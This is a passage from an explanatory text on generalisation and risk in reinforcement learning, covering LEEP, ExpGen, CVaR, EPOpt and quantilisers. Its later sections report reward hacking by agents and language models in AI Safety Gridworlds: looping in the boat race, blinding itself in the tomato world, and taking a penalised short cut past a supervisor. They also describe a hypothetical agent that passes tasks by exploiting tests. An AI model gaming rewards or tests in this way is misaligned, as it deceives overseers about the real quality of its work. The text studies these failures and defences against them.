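Suppose a new picture has only two possible labels, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with memory should guess the more likely label first and then the other, which takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 guesses on average.

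A memoryless agent has to use the same probabilities for every guess. If it picks the likelier label with probability q, it needs 1/q guesses on average when that label is right and 1/(1 − q) when the other one is, so

expected guesses = 0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q)

This is lowest when q/(1 − q) = √(0.8/0.2) = 2, so q = 2/3.

| Policy | Expected number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Likelier label first, then the other | 1.2 |
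| Random, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.8 |
| Random, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Random, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | 2.0 |
| Likelier label every time | Never finishes in a fifth of cases |

With any number of labels, the best memoryless policy picks each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, so its guesses are spread more evenly than the probabilities themselves. Guessing in direct proportion to the probabilities would do no better here than guessing uniformly at random.

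If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary classification, it should always choose the more likely label. Memory or randomness can help a reinforcement learning agent because a mistake affects the rest of the episode.

### When general-purpose randomness helps

A simple way to get a random policy is *maximum-entropy* training, which adds a reward for unpredictable actions. SAC, the method behind SMERL, works this way. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, describes why such randomness might make an agent robust. Suppose that going up from A leads to B by one path and going down leads there by 99 equally good ones. Ordinary training has no preference, but a policy that also values entropy goes down 99 times as often as up, and so keeps more ways open. (As in the valley, this helps less if one flood would close all 99.)

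Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2019 that maximum-entropy training is optimal for some kinds of uncertainty about the goal. In Ghosh and colleagues' restatement, the agent trains on a one-step task where action k earns rₖ. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy chooses action k with probability proportional to exp(rₖ). This is also the best memoryless policy for a guessing game in which k is the right answer with probability proportional to exp(2rₖ).

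For the two labels above, the rewards would have to differ by ln 2, about 0.69. Training then gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which are best for beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. If the rewards differed by twice as much, the agent would choose the labels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and need 2.0 guesses on average. The method is therefore optimal only if the rewards happen to encode the right beliefs. With rewards that change over time, the result extends to tasks where the agent has to reach a particular state but doesn't know which one.

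Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can also fail badly. In their example, the agent descends a tree, going left or right at each level. The goal is either at the far left of the bottom row or at the far right, with equal probability. If the agent ends up anywhere else, it starts again from the top. A good memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the top and keeps going that way. A policy that chooses at random at every level tends to end up near the middle, where the goal never is.

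Their formulas give the following returns for a tree with fifty levels, a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.99:

| Policy | Chance of reaching the goal per descent | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Far left first, then far right (needs memory) | Certain by the second descent | 0.49 |
| Coin toss at the top, then straight on | 50% | 0.43 |
| Always left | 100% or 0%, depending on the goal | 0.30 |
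| Coin toss at the top, then straight on with probability 0.9 at each level | At most 0.3% | 0.004 |
| Coin toss at every level | About 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost 0 |

So in this tree, a little randomness at every level is far worse than none, and a single coin toss in the right place is better than either. Standard maximum-entropy methods reward randomness regardless of what the agent knows. The two proofs are consistent, because Eysenbach and Levine's result applies when the rewards already reflect the agent's uncertainty, and the tree's rewards don't.

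This may explain why randomness reduced overfitting in CoinRun but often did not in mazes. The amount of randomness did not depend on how much information the agent had about the level in either case.

### LEEP

An agent must estimate its own uncertainty if it is to act randomly only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues get this estimate by training several policies, each on a different selection of levels. Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), has four steps.

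1. **Resample the levels.** The program draws levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make a separate set for each policy. Some levels appear more than once and others not at all. (If it makes 200 draws from 200 levels, each set omits about 37% of them.) Each set stands in for one environment that the agent might be in.
2. **Train a policy on each set.** Each policy learns with PPO on its own levels.
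3. **Link the policies.** For each action, the program takes the highest probability that any policy gives it, then rescales these figures so that they add up to 1.
4. **Penalise disagreement.** Each policy loses reward in proportion to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the linked policy.

The linked policy is the one that acts in the new environment.

Suppose three of four policies go left with probability 0.95 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.95. Their average would go left with probability 0.725. The link instead takes the highest probability any policy gives each direction, which is 0.95 for both, and rescales these to 0.5. One differing policy is therefore enough to remove the linked policy's preference for left. Each policy is penalised for its divergence from the linked policy, here 0.49. This penalty falls if the policies come to favour the same direction or become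 less certain. Where all four give the same probabilities, the penalty is zero, even if they strongly favour one direction.

A likely reason the method works is that each policy trains on some levels that others do not. On those levels, the other policies behave as they would in a new environment, and the penalty discourages a policy from relying on a memorised solution that the others would not have found.

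The theory behind LEEP is a lower bound on the return of a single policy π across n possible environments:

return of π ≥ average over i of [ R_i(π_i) − C × average of √KL(π_i‖π) ]

where R_i(π_i) is the return of policy i in its own environment, and C = √2 × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)². If each policy does well in its own environment and π can imitate all of them, π does well across the whole collection. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies maximising an objective of this form combine into the best memoryless policy for that collection.

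However, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, while C is about 14,000, so the policies would have to be almost identical for the bound to guarantee anything. The proof motivates LEEP but doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which has a small penalty weight of 1 and omits the square root.

### How LEEP performed

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies and 200 training levels on four Procgen games known for large generalisation gaps. The four policies split the number of training steps given to a single PPO agent. Over five runs, LEEP scored well above PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish, its average score was about the same as PPO's, but its scores varied less between runs. LEEP had a smaller gap between training and test scores than PPO in all four games. In Maze with only 50 training levels,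 PPO became worse on new levels than its untrained starting policy, but LEEP did not.

In Maze and Heist, an ensemble without LEEP's disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Linking the policies by the average instead of the maximum also lowered the test score. Distral, a similarly structured method for learning several tasks together, sped up training but did not bring the same benefit on new levels. Training several policies therefore helps on its own, but the penalty and the way the policies are linked also contribute.

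LEEP did much worse in a later comparison. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran it on all 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps. Its average test score was below PPO's in 13 of them. In many games LEEP had failed to learn even the training levels. On Miner, for example, it scored 1.9 in training, while PPO scored 11.3. Dividing the training steps among several policies may be part of the reason, although Zisselman and colleagues report a similar pattern after 50 million steps. Random actions may also do more harm in a fast game than in a maze, where a wrong turn usually only wastes time.

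Resampling doesn't help when every training level shares the same misleading pattern. If the coin is at the far right of every training level, it is at the far right of every resampled level too. All four policies might agree on running to the right, and the penalty would then be zero even though they were all pursuing the wrong goal. Agreement between the policies is evidence that a behaviour doesn't depend on which levels the agent happened to see, but not that the behaviour is right.

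### Why LEEP penalises the differences that a repertoire needs

SMERL and LEEP both aim for good performance in new environments, but SMERL rewards policies for differing from one another, while LEEP penalises them for it. The two methods make different assumptions about what the agent can do in a new environment.

In the valley, the difference between the bridge and road policies is valuable only to an agent that can switch between them. If the agent can try both and keep the better one, its expected return is 0.892. If it has to commit without a trial and chooses by tossing a coin, its expected return is the average of 0.72 and 0.774, or 0.747, which is worse than the 0.774 it would get by always taking the road.

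LEEP has to produce one policy for all the possible environments. When its policies choose different actions in the same state, the linked policy can't match all of them, and the divergence in the bound measures how much it may lose. Penalising this divergence pushes the policies towards behaviour that would be acceptable whichever environment turned out to be real.

### Averaging several copies of one policy

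LEEP changes how the agent trains, whereas *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) builds the ensemble after training. Several new networks, the students, are trained to copy the choices of the trained agent, the teacher, on a stored set of states. The students differ only in their random starting weights. In a new environment, the agent averages their outputs.

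Copies of one policy can behave differently in new conditions, as the taxi networks did. If these differences are partly accidental, averaging across the copies should cancel some of them out.

For a restricted class of tasks, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

best possible return − return of the ensemble ≤ L × (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

N is the number of students. κ measures how far the most unfamiliar test situation is from the nearest training situation. L, C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the task, the networks and the data. Adding students shrinks the second term but not the first, so averaging can't make up for missing variety in training.

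The proof assumes that the test situations are symmetrical versions of the training ones, such as rotations, and that the best action stays the same under the symmetry. The teacher has to be optimal in training but can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. The proof also assumes that the networks are infinitely wide and that the dynamics and the policy are very smooth. If the discount factor is 0.99 and differences between states carry over undiminished from one step to the next, the smoothness condition allows the policy's action to change by only about 1% as much as the state does, and few useful controllers are that unresponsive.

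The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. In the first, a simulated arm has to move its hand to a target, with its shoulder at some point on a circle around the target. The students trained on two, four or eight evenly spaced shoulder positions and were tested on any position on the circle. For these rotations, the angle between a test position and the nearest training position determines κ.

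| Shoulder positions in training | Number of students | κ | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The training return was 1.16 or 1.17 in every case, so again it did not reflect the differences. Larger ensembles and more varied training both helped, as the bound suggests, but going from four positions to eight helped more than going from one student to a hundred.

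The second experiment used a small world of four rooms, which lacks the symmetry that the proof requires. An ensemble of ten students did better than a single student on new layouts. Students also did better when they copied the teacher on a wider range of states from the same training layouts. The best combination beat the teacher, and collecting the extra data took only about 12% more steps in the environment.

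The students have to copy the right actions on those extra states. Half of one data set came from the teacher and half from a policy that only explored. Students trained on it did well when they learned what the teacher would have done in each state. They did much worse when they copied the actions actually taken, because half of those came from the exploring policy, which did not try to reach the goal.

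### Exploring when the policies disagree

Averaging policies hides their disagreement, which an agent can instead use as a warning. Zisselman and colleagues developed ExpGen, which follows its ensemble when enough members agree and explores when they don't.

The method relies on an observation about exploration. They trained agents to visit as many different states as possible, with a reward for each state that was unlike those earlier in the same episode. (This maximises the entropy of the states the agent visits, whereas SAC maximises the entropy of its actions.) After training on 200 levels, these agents explored new levels almost as well as familiar ones. Agents trained to earn the game's own reward had much larger gaps:

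| Game | Gap for exploring | Gap for the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Their suggested explanation is that a policy for exploring contains no information about where the goals were, so it has less to memorise.

ExpGen trains one such exploring policy and ten ordinary ones, with no penalty for disagreement. At each step in a new level, the ten policies each choose an action. If enough of them choose the same one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps to try to reach a state where the ten agree again. The number is random because the agent could otherwise get stuck, with the exploring policy moving it out of a state and the ten moving it straight back.

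The table gives average scores on new levels for some of the 16 games. IDAAC trains the agent to ignore irrelevant features of what it sees, and ExpGen can use either PPO or IDAAC to train its ensemble.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
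| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

ExpGen is strongest in Maze and Heist, where the agent has to find its way and can usually recover from a wrong turn. In BigFish and Plunder, IDAAC accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Zisselman and colleagues say that ExpGen substantially outperforms LEEP in every game, but ExpGen with PPO has a slightly lower average than LEEP on Leaper.

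Another of their experiments shows that memory alone is not enough, although the best policy for a new environment generally needs it. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes, hiding the walls and the goal of each. It succeeded on 85% of the training mazes but did only about as well as random moves on new ones. An agent can solve the training mazes by bumping into walls until it recognises which maze it is in, then replaying the solution. Memory helps in a new environment only if the agent has learned to use it to investigate that environment.

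Exploring when uncertain is also a poor choice if a wrong action could be disastrous. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a second ensemble to estimate how good each action is, so that the agent could avoid unsafe ones.

*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead makes a walking robot move more cautiously when its conditions are uncertain. A network uses the robot's recent movements to make several estimates of those conditions, such as how the ground or the robot's body is behaving. If the estimates agree, the policy adapts to them. The more they vary, the closer the policy moves to a robust way of walking, which it learned in simulation while an adversary pushed the robot. A single policy therefore learns both to adapt to familiar conditions and to walk robustly in unfamiliar ones.

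## Risk in the choice among policies that all achieve the task

A robot may have two gaits that both get it across a room, one fast and one steady. The fast gait usually earns more, but on a slippery floor it may end in a fall. The better choice depends on how likely a fall is and how much worse a fall is than a slow walk. We can't infer either from the fact that both gaits succeeded in training.

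### Where the risk comes from

One source of risk is chance within a known environment. If a wheel slips on one step in a hundred, practice lets the agent learn how often this happens, but it doesn't stop the slips. The agent can only avoid places where a slip would do a lot of damage.

Another source of risk is not knowing which environment the policy will face, which is the epistemic uncertainty discussed in the previous section. The delivery robot doesn't know whether the river has flooded, but it could find out by looking.

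The success test may also be wrong. Suppose a program records a delivery whenever the parcel comes within ten metres of the address. A robot that throws parcels over the hedge then passes every time. Training the robot for longer or on more streets would improve its throwing but would not reveal the fault, because the same program scores every episode.

### The path beside the cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the first kind of risk with a task called cliff walking. The agent moves on a grid with four rows and twelve columns. It has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

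The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a path along the top row takes 17. Both reach the goal. If the agent always moves as intended, their returns are −13 and −17.

Now suppose that the agent slips over the edge with probability s at each of the ten cells beside the cliff, and that a slip on the top row does no harm. A fall costs 100 and wastes about 6.5 moves, so

return of the short path ≈ −13 − 106.5 × [(1 − s)⁻¹⁰ − 1]

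where the square brackets contain the average number of falls before a successful crossing. With s = 0.1%, the short path's return is about −14.1, still better than −17. The two paths are equal at about s = 0.37%, and with s = 1% the short path drops to about −24.

The slips can come from the agent's own exploration. In the textbook's experiment, the agent takes a random action on one step in ten, which sends it over the edge on about 2.5% of its steps beside the cliff. An algorithm called Q-learning learns the short path anyway, because it values each action as if the agent would act perfectly afterwards. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns a safer path because it assumes the agent will go on acting as it does now, random moves included. Sarsa therefore earns more reward during training, but the short path is better once exploration stops.

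*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small world where this difference matters more. The agent can collect gold worth 50 and, on the way, drink whisky for a bonus of 5. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time. Q-learning still values drinking as if the agent could then walk straight to the gold, while Sarsa learns that drinking leads to a poor return.

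### Measures of risk

With s = 0.1%, the short path has the higher expected return, but about one crossing in a hundred includes a fall and ends with a return near −120. Someone who has only one robot may prefer a guaranteed return of −17. There are several ways to quantify this preference.

A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return:

score = E[G] − λ Var(G)

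where λ sets how strongly variation counts. The *worst case* is the lowest return that the policy can get under any condition on the list. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over that worst fraction. It is also the solution of a small maximisation problem:

CVaR_α(G) = max over y of [ y − E[max(y − G, 0)] / α ]

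The best threshold y is the VaR. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Some papers label CVaR by the fraction left out, so their 95% CVaR is the 5% CVaR here. On the cliff with s = 0.1%, the 5% CVaR is about −34 for the short path and −17 for the top row, so the top row becomes the better choice under this measure.

In the river valley, the risk comes from ignorance of the conditions. If the robot has one attempt, the routes compare as follows.

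| Route | Expected return | Variance | Worst case | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.72 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Riverside path | 0.704 | 0.124 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 0.774 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.43 |

For the bridge, the worst fifth of outcomes are all floods, with a return of 0. For the road, half of the worst fifth are rockfalls, also with a return of 0, and the other half are ordinary trips with a return of 0.86, so the average is 0.43. Either route can be blocked, so the worst-case return is 0 for both and can't be used to choose between them.

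Minimising the largest *regret* (the shortfall from the best return possible in the same environment) means choosing the bridge over the road, although expected return and CVaR both favour the road. The bridge's largest regret is 0.86, in a flood. The road's is 0.90, in a rockfall, when the bridge would have earned 0.90.

The variance penalty ranks the road first, but with λ = 3 it also ranks the path (0.332) above the bridge (0.331), even though the path earns no more than the bridge under any condition. This happens because the penalty counts the bridge's better result on a good day as extra variation. The penalty also depends on the units of reward. Gagne and Dayan (2021) point out in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* that variance does not scale in proportion to the rewards.

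VaR has a different weakness, in that it doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are. If a rockfall buried the robot and the return were −10, the road's 20% VaR would still be 0.86, but its 20% CVaR would fall from 0.43 to −4.57.

*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) computes CVaR using a second interpretation of it. CVaR is the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if it may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. When α = 0.2, the limit is a factor of five. The adversary can then raise the chance of a rockfall from 0.1 to 0.5, which cuts the road's expected return to 0.43, and can make a flood certain, which cuts the bridge's to 0. The 20% CVaR is therefore also the lowest expected return a policy could have if the designer's estimates of the dangers are too low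 by a factor of up to five.

### If the robot can try again

These figures change if the robot gets a second attempt. Suppose each failure costs c, and ignore the extra delay. A robot that tries the bridge first and then the road expects

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × (0.86 − c) = 0.892 − 0.2c

and one that tries the road first expects

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × (0.90 − c) = 0.864 − 0.1c

Starting with the bridge is better only when c is below 0.28. With c = 0, the robot gets the same 0.892 as an agent with free trials. With c = 0.5, it expects 0.792 if it starts with the bridge and 0.814 if it starts with the road.

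A robot that maximises its 20% CVaR would start with the road, however small the cost c. The worst fifth of its outcomes averages 0.86 − c if it starts with the bridge. If it starts with the road, the average is 0.88 − c/2 when c is above 0.04 and 0.86 otherwise.

### When several policies have the same CVaR

At 10% or any lower level, all three routes have a CVaR of 0, so CVaR does not distinguish between them, just as success in training did not. Rigter and colleagues show that such ties also arise among policies with the best possible CVaR, and propose choosing the one with the best expected value.

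In their example, which uses costs instead of returns, the agent lands by chance in a high-cost state with probability 0.1, and its 10% CVaR is 10. In the other 90% of runs, any behaviour whose total cost never exceeds 10 leaves the CVaR unchanged. In those runs, an earlier method by Yinlam Chow and others picks the action with the lowest worst-case cost, which is needlessly cautious because another action has a lower average cost and still never costs more than 10.

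Rigter and colleagues' agent starts with a policy that has the best possible CVaR. Once good luck has taken the current run out of the worst fraction α of runs, the agent switches to the policy with the best average cost among those that can't push the total cost past the VaR. In a betting game, an agent using the earlier method usually stops betting after it wins the jackpot. The new agent keeps betting with money it can lose without ending up among the worst runs.

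They compared the methods over 20,000 episodes each. The table shows two of their four tasks, with α = 2%. In one, a shop decides how much stock to buy, and I have restated its costs as profits.

| What the agent optimises | Shop's profit, worst 2% | Shop's profit, average | Drive across Los Angeles, worst 2% | Drive, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, earlier method | 14 | 114 | 210 min | 167 min |
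| CVaR, then average | 13 | 150 | 211 min | 164 min |
| Average only | −16 | 164 | 316 min | 120 min |

The small differences between the first two rows in the worst 2% are within sampling error. In the shop, the tie-break recovers about 70% of the average profit that the earlier method lost. On the roads, it recovers only about 7% of the lost time, so most of the delay caused by caution there is unavoidable. All of this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities, so the only risk considered is from chance.

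### Plans that the agent abandons

CVaR is harder to optimise than expected return. Ordinary planning works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best action in each state, regardless of how the agent got there. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, explain that this fails for CVaR because whether a loss belongs to the worst fraction depends on the VaR, which depends on what the agent will do later. Fixing the threshold y in advance makes the problem an ordinary one, but the planner then has to solve it for many values of y.

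Their own work concerns the CVaR of the cost at each step instead of the total cost, which suits an investor who can't tolerate large swings along the way. The only thresholds to try are then the costs that can occur in a single step.

An agent that recalculates its CVaR as it goes may also abandon its own plan. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, the agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands in state B. At B it can take 0 for certain or gamble, with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. With α at 10%, the agent at the start considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, which is everything that can happen at B. The gamble averages 0.7 there, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent recalculates its 10% CVaR at B, it considers only the −2 and takes the certain 0.

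Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of applying CVaR to a sequence of choices:

- *Fixed* CVaR uses the same α afresh in every state, so the agent abandons the gamble.
- *Precommitted* CVaR judges everything from the start. The agent adjusts α after each step, from 10% at the start to 100% at B, and keeps to its plan.
- *Nested* CVaR takes, at each step, the CVaR of the next step's CVaR. This is consistent over time, but the caution compounds. When they added a 0.1% chance of −5 after state B, the nested agent preferred a certain loss of 4.

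They then tested the three versions in a small gridworld. The agent starts at the top left. Leaving on the right earns 3, quitting on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom into lava costs 15. Each move may knock the agent down a row, and moves to the right do so twice as often as moves to the left. With α = 18%, the optimal policies were:

| Version of CVaR | At the start | After a knock towards the lava |
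|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Heads for the goal | Still heads for the goal |
| Fixed | Heads for the goal | Turns back to quit |
| Nested | Quits | Quits |

So a designer who asks for "the policy with the best 18% CVaR" has not yet specified a policy. The precommitted version gives the best result judged from the start, but it requires the agent to take bigger risks when it is already in trouble. That may be acceptable for an investment plan but not for a robot working near people. The versions differ less at much higher or lower values of α.

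### A bridge over lava

CVaR needs a list of possible outcomes, and an agent that trained in a single environment doesn't have one. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, for example, the agent learns to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lake of lava. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower, so an agent that memorised its moves walks into the lava.

If lava may move after training, an agent can avoid it in two ways. It can watch where the lava is and steer around it, or it can take the path that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training environment. The second policy doesn't require a list of possible changes, and it protects the agent from changes that it doesn't notice in time. But it assumes that danger will appear close to where it was before.

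Scores in such worlds are clearer if they separate harmless failures from disasters. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses 5 × 5 grids with one lava cell and one goal, and reports the percentage of grids that the agent solves and the percentage in which it reaches the lava. The second percentage distinguishes an agent that solves 90% of the grids and runs out of time in the rest from one that also solves 90% but walks into the lava in the rest.

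In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models from 2025 text versions of Leike and colleagues' worlds. In the shifted lava world, the average scores were −55, −35, −34 and −7, against a maximum of about 40. The models had no practice in the original lava world, so these scores don't measure transfer from it, and the prompt didn't tell them the goal. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini wrongly concluded that it was level with the gap and moved up into the lava above it. It had misread the map, so a preference for caution would have helped only if it had led the model to keep further from the lava.

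### Training on the worst environments

With a simulator, a designer can create the missing list by varying the environment. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) does this and then trains on the worst part of the list, which approximately maximises CVaR. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it varied the body's mass, ground friction, and the damping and inertia of the joints. In each round, it drew 240 versions of the robot, ran one episode with each, and updated the policy using only the episodes with the lowest returns.

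The next table shows how the policies performed across the range of robots, with different shares of episodes used for training.

| Training | Average return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical robot | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied robots, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied robots, worst 50% | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied robots, worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
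| Varied robots, worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Training on varied robots alone nearly doubled the average return. Training on the worst 10% of episodes then lowered that average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The benefit was not consistent across cutoffs. Training on the worst half lowered the 10th percentile, and so did going from 10% to 5%. The selection also mixed two sources of risk. Since each robot had only one episode per round, a low return could come from a difficult robot or from an unlucky start with an easy one.

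Packer and colleagues independently tested EPOpt on six tasks. With PPO and a simple network, EPOpt raised the success rate from 71% to 85% under conditions like those in training and from 48% to 59% under unfamiliar ones. With A2C, another standard algorithm, it lowered the success rate under unfamiliar conditions from 64% to 2%, because the agents generally failed to learn the task. Plain A2C, which has no special treatment of risk, therefore did better under unfamiliar conditions than either version of EPOpt, although EPOpt with PPO did best under familiar ones.

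Rajeswaran and colleagues had warned of a similar problem. Training on only the worst episodes from the start was unstable, since an agent that sees only its failures struggles to discover what works. They therefore used all episodes for the first hundred rounds. Packer and colleagues did the same and still had the problem, so this precaution isn't always enough.

### What caution costs, and what it cannot cover

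Risk aversion can reduce expected return. In the valley it does not, because the road also has the highest expected return. If the flood had a probability of 8% and the rockfall 5%, the bridge would have an expected return of 0.828 and the road 0.817. Choosing the road would then mean a loss of about 1% in expected return, but would raise the 20% CVaR from 0.54 to 0.645. In Hopper the loss was 5%, and the average drive across Los Angeles became 37% longer.

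A designer who wants to avoid disasters can put their true harm into the reward and maximise the average, if someone can quantify that harm and there are enough runs for the average to matter. A company with ten thousand robots can ignore the variation caused by slipping wheels because its total will be close to the expected total, but a patient who receives one treatment can't ignore the variation in outcomes. Having many robots protects the company less when the risk comes from ignorance, and not at all if they all work in the same valley and one flood stops every robot that uses the bridge.

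The more serious objection is that CVaR depends on a guessed range of environments, so it protects against dangers the designer underestimated but not against ones the designer left out. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot never thought of floods. The bridge would then be open in every environment on the list, and its CVaR would be 0.90 at every level. The adversary who may multiply each probability by five would not change this, because the probability of a flood would still be zero.

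EPOpt's results weaken this objection a little. In one experiment, every robot in training had the same body mass, while friction, damping and inertia varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied too. Perhaps learning to handle different friction also taught it to recover its balance. When the target robot was far outside the assumed range, Rajeswaran and colleagues let the program revise the range using data from that robot, and it found a good policy after 11 episodes. But the target robot was itself simulated, so it could fall over without damage, and the revision was reliable only if the original range gave the target a reasonable probability. Packer and colleagues chose their ranges by hand so that ordinary policies would struggle, which is a useful test but gives little indication of how often such conditions occur.

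### When the success test is wrong

In the examples so far, each policy achieved its task in training. Leike and colleagues also built worlds in which the reward only appears to measure success at the task. Each world has a hidden performance score that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted.

In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track, and it earns a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can collect the same reward by moving back and forth over one tile. The two policies are equally successful by return, so no margin ε can separate them. In another environment, the agent waters tomato plants and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. If it puts a bucket on its head, it sees no dry plants and gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

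Çağatan and Zhao's language models had learned nothing about these worlds in advance, but their rewards and hidden scores still came apart.

| World and model | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor, GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomatoes, GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat race, GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In the absent-supervisor world, a short cut crosses a tile that carries a penalty of 30. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the agent's reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. An agent that always took the short cut would therefore have an average gap of 15 between its reward and its hidden score. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7. The model preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was present, so the gap isn't evidence that it behaved well only under supervision.

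In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed round the track and got both a higher reward and a higher hidden score. A faulty reward can lead an agent to settle on a poor policy even when the right policy would get more reward.

Some of these failures may be misunderstandings, since the prompts did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told a weaker model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below 48. When they trained smaller models on the rewards, the gap between reward and hidden score widened. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

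The hidden score can be wrong too. In a world that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose.

Whether cheating counts as success can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose one agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and passes another 50 by exploiting the tests, while a second solves 60 honestly and never cheats. The first scores 90% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure, while the second scores 60% either way.

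### Drawing from a trusted distribution

If nobody knows where the success test is wrong, choosing the highest-scoring policy is dangerous, because that policy may well be an exploit. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative, the *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution b of policies that people have reason to trust, such as the ways human drivers deliver parcels. It ranks these policies by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws a policy at random from that fraction.

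This limits the harm from errors in the test. Let C(π) be the hidden cost of policy π, which must not be negative. The quantiliser gives probability zero to the policies it discards and divides the probability of the others by q, so for every policy

Q(π) ≤ b(π) / q

Multiplying both sides by C(π) and adding up over all policies gives

E_Q[C] ≤ E_b[C] / q

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, whatever the test got wrong.

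Suppose one delivery in a thousand under the base distribution is a throw over the hedge. The throw scores highest because it is quick, but it does 100 units of hidden harm, while every other delivery does none.

| Choice of policy | Chance of throwing the parcel | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the base distribution | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Quantiliser, best 10% | 1% | 1 |
| Quantiliser, best 1% | 10% | 10 |
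| Highest score | 100% | 100 |

A smaller q gives a better average score but weaker protection. The agent's own search for a high score can multiply the probability of a bad policy by at most 1/q, just as an adversary in CVaR can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most 1/α.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. Drawing at random from the succeeding policies under a prior, as in the earlier PAC-Bayes calculation, is quantilising with q equal to m, the share of the prior that succeeds. With m = 10⁻⁶, the hidden cost could be a million times its average under the prior. The PAC-Bayes bound contained only the logarithm of 1/m because each training environment gave independent evidence about failures. Training gives no evidence about hidden costs, so the full factor of 1/m remains. There is also little reason to trust a prior of randomly weighted networks.

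The agent also has to draw a whole policy at once. If it instead drew each action from the best half of a trusted distribution, the factor could double at every step and reach about a million after twenty steps.

### When diverse successes include exploits

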